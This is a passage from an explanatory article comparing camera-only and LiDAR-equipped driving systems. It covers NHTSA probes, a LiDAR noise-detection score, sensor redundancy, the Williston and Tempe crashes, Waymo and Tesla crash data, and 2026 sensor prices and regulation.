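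An open investigation does not establish that a defect exists. On the day NHTSA sent its July letter, it closed another Tesla case without seeking a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the case had been open since 2022 and that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. The nine crashes also don't give a crash rate, which would require knowing how many miles cars drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust, and a comparison with human drivers or other systems in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

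There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate audit, NHTSA noted that Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

### Recognising abnormal LiDAR data

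LiDAR needs degradation detection as well, because rain, dust or a hardware fault can fill a point cloud with false points. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* describes a quality score that requires no training data. The software divides the LiDAR's view into a grid of small cells and calculates how well neighbouring points in each cell agree on distance:

I = (N / W) × sum of w_ij (r_i − r̄)(r_j − r̄) / sum of (r_i − r̄)²

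N is the number of points in the cell, r_i is the distance to point i, and r̄ is the average distance. The first sum runs over all pairs of different points. The weight w_ij is larger for points that are close together in the LiDAR's view, and W is the sum of the weights.

Suppose a cell contains four evenly spaced points in a row, and the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the angle between points. If the distances are 20, 20, 40 and 40 metres, as they might be at the edge of a car in front of a wall, I is 0.11. If they alternate between 20 and 40 metres, as they might in spray, I is −0.72. The ordinary variance is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. A cell with only one point gets −1, because isolated points are usually noise.

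The software then multiplies I by a factor that grows as the points become fainter than normal, and averages the results over all cells. As intended, the factor lowers negative scores, but it also raises positive ones, so a dense cluster of faint rain points could in principle look like good data. The factor still helped in the team's recordings of heavy rain, probably because enough cells already had negative scores.

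The team tested the score on more than 10,000 miles of data from LiDARs on lorries, checking one frame per second. Of about 82,800 frames, roughly 16,000 scored below −0.4 and contained noticeable noise, mostly from rain, fog and dust. Only about 250 scored below −0.4 without noticeable noise, and most of these false alarms came from vehicles passing close by, power lines and plants. The table shows how these two groups change with a stricter threshold.

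| Threshold | Noisy frames still flagged | False alarms remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | about 16,000 | about 250 |
| −0.5 | over 70% | about 25% |
| −1.0 | over 15% | under 1% |

The team suggests a strict threshold for deciding when a vehicle has left the conditions it can handle, because very low scores usually mean heavy rain or dense fog. The team did not count noisy frames that scored above −0.4, so the share of all noisy frames that the method misses is unknown. The test didn't measure whether a warning would have come early enough to avoid a crash. With one check per second, a lorry moving at 25 metres per second could travel 25 metres before the software detected a problem.

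The score also detected a fault not caused by weather. When a LiDAR with defective shielding passed a mobile-phone mast, interference filled its point cloud with false points for about ten seconds. Some other frames contained noise with no cause visible in the camera images, and the team suspects sunlight.

This method detects points that shouldn't be there, but a LiDAR can also lose points without producing noise. Mud on the cover is fairly easy to recognise, because the returns disappear from the same directions in scan after scan while the vehicle moves. A single missing object is harder to notice. A black car that returns no echo still blocks the laser from the road behind it, so software can check for missing road points and treat the gap as a possible obstacle. But a wet patch of road can leave a similar gap, and at long range the road returns too few points for a gap to stand out.

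## Whether driving systems need LiDAR

Whether a driving system needs LiDAR depends on how safe it has to be. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to a person when glare blinds its cameras, but a robotaxi can't. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov describes reliability as a "ladder of nines", on which each step, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly ten times as much work as the last. Supporters of camera-only systems mostly argue that a car can be as reliable as a human driver without LiDAR, while supporters of LiDAR mostly focus on exceeding that level.

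### The argument for cameras alone

**People drive by sight.** At a Tesla event in April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, pointed out that the audience had driven there using their eyes, not lasers. Visible light is therefore enough for driving at a human level, as Dolgov accepts, but today's cameras and networks may not match human eyes and brains. Human driving is also a low standard in the dark. In the United States, the death rate per mile is about three times as high at night as by day, although alcohol and tiredness explain part of the difference.

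Camera-only advocates reply that most human crashes have little to do with eyesight. Cameras can cover all directions at once, and alcohol and fatigue don't affect software, so a car with vision no better than a human's could still be much safer than a human driver. This argument is plausible for ordinary driving but less convincing for a low sun or an unlit road, where vision itself is the limit.

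**Roads suit human eyes.** Musk has argued that engineers designed the road system, with its signs, signals and painted lines, for eyes and brains. This is a good argument for having cameras, but pedestrians, fallen cargo and broken-down lorries aren't designed to be visible. Supporters of camera-only driving can answer that a car has to stop if it can't read traffic lights, so its cameras must work wherever it drives, and LiDAR then adds little. But a traffic light produces its own light, so a camera that reads it easily can still miss a person in a dark coat underneath.

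**Networks can learn depth.** Karpathy also showed networks estimating distance from video, and called LiDAR a shortcut that avoids the real problem of recognising things. In the tests covered earlier, however, such networks were less accurate than LiDAR by day and often worse at night. Tesla itself has used LiDAR in development. Luminar, a US manufacturer, told investors that Tesla was its largest LiDAR customer in early 2024.

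A few LiDARs on test cars are much cheaper than several on every car, though. Driving also needs less precision than benchmarks reward. If a network places a stopped lorry at 132 metres when it is 120 metres away, a car at 108 km/h still has room to brake, and the error shrinks as the car approaches. Missing the lorry is far more dangerous. Tesla doesn't publish scores on public benchmarks, so outsiders can't compare how often its networks and LiDAR networks miss objects.

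**Conflicting sensors can add errors.** In August 2025, Musk wrote that LiDAR and radar reduce safety, asking "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). The problem is real, since some fusion networks perform worse at night than LiDAR alone. But removing the LiDAR makes little sense when the bad data came from the camera, and two cameras can also disagree.

Musk's evidence was his claim that Waymo's cars can't drive on highways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo opened some freeway routes to passengers in November 2025. A better version of Musk's argument is that each additional sensor can detect obstacles that aren't there, and braking hard for no reason on a highway is dangerous.

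**Cheap sensors allow larger fleets and more data.** IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* gives high cost as a main reason Musk opposes LiDAR. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* estimates that serving the American ride-hailing market would eventually take millions of vehicles, so small differences in cost per car would add up. A larger fleet also records more rare events. According to *Article 39*, Tesla's page of evidence for European regulators, the company's supervised system covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025. If a dangerous kind of glare occurs once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have encountered it about 200 times that year.

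A network can learn from these recordings when to be cautious and what a saturated patch usually hides, but not what a particular patch hides, because the camera never captured it. Supporters can still argue that cheap automated cars would replace dangerous human drivers sooner, and that this could save more lives than perfecting a smaller number of expensive ones. The strength of this argument depends on the price of LiDAR.

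### The argument for LiDAR

LiDAR can detect an object on the road before any software recognises what it is. This matters most for objects that rarely appear in training data, such as an overturned lorry or a sofa that has fallen off a trailer. Since 2022 Tesla has described an "occupancy network" with a similar purpose. It estimates which parts of the space around the car are occupied, without identifying the objects there. But the network infers this from camera images, so it is still vulnerable to glare and darkness.

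The best-supported argument for LiDAR is that it doesn't depend on ambient light. Cui and colleagues found that the number of LiDAR points on nearby vehicles differed by at most 4% between day and night. Headlamps and better cameras reduce the practical advantage on many roads, and fog or mud can remove it.

Musk recently described a situation in which LiDAR could matter. *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's Austin robotaxi service had just extended its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

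A LiDAR with beams 0.1 degrees apart would get roughly 17 points from a kitten 15 centimetres tall and 30 centimetres long at 30 metres, but only about four at 60 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 metres to stop if its software reacts within half a second, so on a city street the points from 30 metres could arrive in time. Lambert's claim that radar handles this problem too is doubtful, because a kitten reflects far less than a pedestrian and the radar has to separate its echo from that of the road.

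Tesla has since begun offering rides around the clock in all its cities, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The change could reflect better software or a different judgement of the risk. Tesla hasn't published test results that would show which.

### How much a second sensor reduces risk

The remaining argument for LiDAR is that it fails in different situations from a camera. Suppose each sensor misses one dangerous object in 1,000. Reliability engineers often describe overlapping failures with a number β, the share of each sensor's misses that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both miss the same object is then:

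P(both miss) = β × p + (1 − β)² × p²

Here p is the chance that one sensor misses an object, which is 0.001. The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide.

| Share of misses with a shared cause (β) | Both sensors miss | Improvement over one sensor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
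| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

Even a 1% overlap between the two sensors' failures removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit they would give if their failures were fully independent. When the overlap (β) is 10%, making both sensors ten times as reliable lowers the joint miss rate by a factor of only ten, compared with 100 for fully independent failures.

In low sun, two cameras behind the same windscreen are likely to fail together, while a camera and a LiDAR should rarely do so. In dense fog, a camera and a LiDAR are also likely to fail together. Radar is less likely to fail with them in fog, so the argument for redundancy supports radar as well as LiDAR.

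A parked vehicle blocks the view of both cameras and LiDAR. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall SUV and that its car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

The table is also based on a car that reacts when either sensor detects the object. False alarms from the two sensors then add up, so if each independently reports a false obstacle once in 1,000 miles, the car gets about two false alarms in that distance. This gives developers a reason to make the software wait for confirmation, which loses some of the benefit of having two sensors.

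### Fatal crashes in Williston and Tempe

On a clear afternoon in May 2016, a lorry turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car drove under the trailer at 74 mph without braking, killing its driver. Tesla wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the trailer's white side against a brightly lit sky. The car had a camera and a radar. Fortune (2016) reported later that year that Tesla's next self-driving system would again use cameras and radar without LiDAR.

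According to the NTSB's 2017 report on this crash, Tesla hadn't designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic braking reacted. Carmakers had built such systems mainly to avoid hitting the rear of vehicles ahead. Musk said that the radar ignores objects that look like overhead signs, to avoid false braking. The car might therefore have failed to brake under a grey sky too, although people often cite the crash as proof that bright light defeats cameras.

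NHTSA concluded that the lorry should have been visible to the car's driver for at least seven seconds, which was enough time to react. The NTSB blamed both the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and found that Autopilot's design had allowed the car driver to stop paying attention. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, shortly before sunrise, so this kind of crash evidently does not require a bright sky.

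A LiDAR would probably have measured the Williston trailer well. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, it would have placed about 15 rows of points on the trailer's 2.7-metre-high white side panel from 100 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 78 metres to stop. But the points would have helped only if the software had been able to brake for crossing traffic.

A driving system that isn't ready can kill someone even if it has LiDAR. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber had equipped with LiDAR, radar and cameras killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs what the software did.

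| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 seconds | 44 mph | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 seconds | 45 mph | LiDAR detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.5 seconds | 45 mph | The classification switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | 44 mph | The software planned to steer around her |
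| 1.2 seconds | 43 mph | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 seconds | 40 mph | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |

At 5.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 100 metres from the pedestrian and could have stopped in about 29 metres. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept failing to detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber's developers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

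Uber had deliberately added the final delay, a one-second wait before emergency braking, so that false alarms wouldn't cause sudden stops. By a rough calculation, braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 16. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The person supervising the car was watching a video on a phone, which the NTSB named as the probable cause.

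The Tempe crash is good evidence both that LiDAR and radar can detect a pedestrian at night in time to stop and that detection alone doesn't make a car safe. The tracking software was a shared cause of failure for every sensor on the car, in the sense used in the redundancy example.

### Automated cars at dawn and dusk

The most cited statistical study of crashes and light is *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024). It compares 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles, matching crashes that happened in similar circumstances. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash than human-driven ones in most situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high when turning.

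The first figure is an odds ratio calculated from crashes alone. Leaving the matching aside, it would come out at about 5.25 if 3% of human drivers' crashes and 14% of automated cars' crashes happened at dawn or dusk:

(0.14 / 0.86) / (0.03 / 0.97) ≈ 5.3

If automated cars also drove 14% of their miles at dawn and dusk, and people only 3%, the ratio would be the same with no added danger. The study has no mileage by lighting, so this remains possible. Dawn and dusk are short, so the result probably depends on few crashes. Companies also reported minor bumps that human drivers rarely report.

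If the effect is real, it would be a problem for both sides of the LiDAR debate. Most of the automated cars testing in California at the time carried LiDAR, so the study would suggest that LiDAR hadn't solved the problem of changing light. But the study doesn't compare cars with and without LiDAR, and it can't separate sensor failures from traffic that is harder to drive in at those hours.

### Waymo and Tesla crash data

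The best independent figures on Waymo come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out motorways. They read hundreds of crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

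Of Waymo's 64 crashes, 26 happened in the dark, or 41%. For human drivers the share was 27%. Teoh and colleagues warn that these shares don't measure risk, because nobody has published the mileage by lighting. The totals still allow a rough check:

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes in the dark per million miles driven at any hour | 0.52 | 1.09 |
| Crashes in the light per million miles driven at any hour | 0.76 | 2.89 |

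Waymo's crash rate in the dark would exceed the human rate only if the share of its miles driven in the dark were less than half the human share, which is unlikely for a taxi service that runs all night. Waymo's lead over human drivers looks smaller in the dark than in the light. This could mean that it drives relatively worse at night, or just that it drives a larger share of its miles at night than humans do.

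Waymo's own figures are larger and more recent. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human benchmarks, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, in 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It doesn't break these figures down by lighting either. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

None of this shows how much LiDAR itself contributes, because Waymo's cars also have radar, detailed maps, different software and remote staff who can advise them. A fair test would run the same cars with and without LiDAR, and no company has published one.

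Tesla's figures look even better at first. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD, or 0.19 per million miles. Next to Waymo's 1.28, this would make Tesla's system almost seven times as safe, but the comparison is meaningless:

- Tesla counts only major collisions, while the IIHS figure includes any crash worth reporting to the police.
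- FSD has a driver who can intervene, so its rate measures the person and the software together. Drivers may also switch it off in glare or fog.
- Many of Tesla's miles are on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. The IIHS study covers only other roads.

Road type also affects comparisons of crash rates over time. Motorhead (2026) notes in the critical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles driven off the motorway rose from 36% to 42% within a year. If such roads have one crash per 3 million miles and motorways have one per 10 million, this shift alone raises the overall crash rate by about 8%.

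Comparing FSD with human drivers has similar problems. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla claims seven times fewer major and minor collisions than the US average. Koopman, a safety researcher, notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this average consists of cars more than 12 years old. Tesla's evidence for Europe uses a better baseline, manually driven Teslas with active safety features on. Against that baseline, the advantage shrinks to 40–69% fewer major collisions. Drivers still choose when to use the system, so even this comparison isn't like for like.

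Raw crash counts are even less informative when the number of miles driven is unknown. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 reported crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, but without mileage. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal records and noted that redactions limit what the public can learn from them. NHTSA's cases involving glare, fog and dust also lack mileage.

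Tesla's driverless service would be the fairest comparison with Waymo, but it has driven too few miles. Carscoops reported 380,000 driverless miles in August 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.5 police-reportable crashes at the rate in the IIHS study, and Waymo about 0.5, so even a record of no crashes would prove little. Loynds reports eight crashes of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in its first two months. Only four involved driverless cars, and several were trivial, such as hitting a pothole at 5 mph.

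### Sensors, prices and rules in late 2026

Nearly all large robotaxi fleets use LiDAR. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Tesla's camera-only approach, lists 4 LiDARs, 13 cameras and 6 radars on Waymo's sixth-generation system, one LiDAR and 16 cameras fewer than on the previous generation. Amazon's Zoox and the Chinese operators Baidu and Pony.ai also combine cameras, LiDAR and radar. Tesla is the main exception. NHTSA (2026) estimated Tesla's robotaxi fleet at 1,000 vehicles in October, while Eastland put Waymo's at about 4,000 in July.

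Carmakers that sell to the public are more divided. Xpeng, a Chinese manufacturer, began selling models without LiDAR in late 2024. BYD announced three versions of its driver-assistance system in early 2025, with LiDAR only on the two more expensive ones. Volvo dropped Luminar's LiDAR from its 2026 models, and Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. That month, the US carmaker Rivian announced that it would add LiDAR to its R2 model from late 2026.

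LiDAR prices have fallen enough to weaken the cost argument. The Velodyne scanner of 2007 cost $75,000. In November 2024 Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, told Reuters that its next mass-market sensor would cost less than $200. Four sensors at $200 each would add 0.4 cents per mile to the cost of a taxi that lasts 200,000 miles. Robotaxis often need more capable sensors, and four at $5,000 each would add 10 cents per mile, which matters in a business that competes on fares. Installation, calibration, cleaning and computing cost extra. Karpathy has argued that these hidden expenses, along with the demands on engineers' attention, are a stronger objection than the price of the sensor.

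No major regulator appears to require LiDAR. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a car to detect traffic at least 46 metres ahead at speeds up to 60 km/h, but leaves the choice of sensor to the manufacturer. NHTSA's 2024 automatic braking rule includes tests with pedestrians in the dark and does not specify a sensor either. The U.S. DOT recommends but does not require combining sensors whose strengths offset one another's weaknesses.

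In Eastland's opinion, Tesla failed to get permission for driverless taxis in California because regulators won't accept cameras alone, but the state's rules for driverless cars don't require a particular type of sensor. In Europe, Tesla used its collision data to support its applications for exemptions, and zecar reports that FSD was in use with regulatory approval in five EU countries by July 2026. Those approvals cover a system with a supervising driver, so they don't show whether regulators would accept a camera-only car without one.
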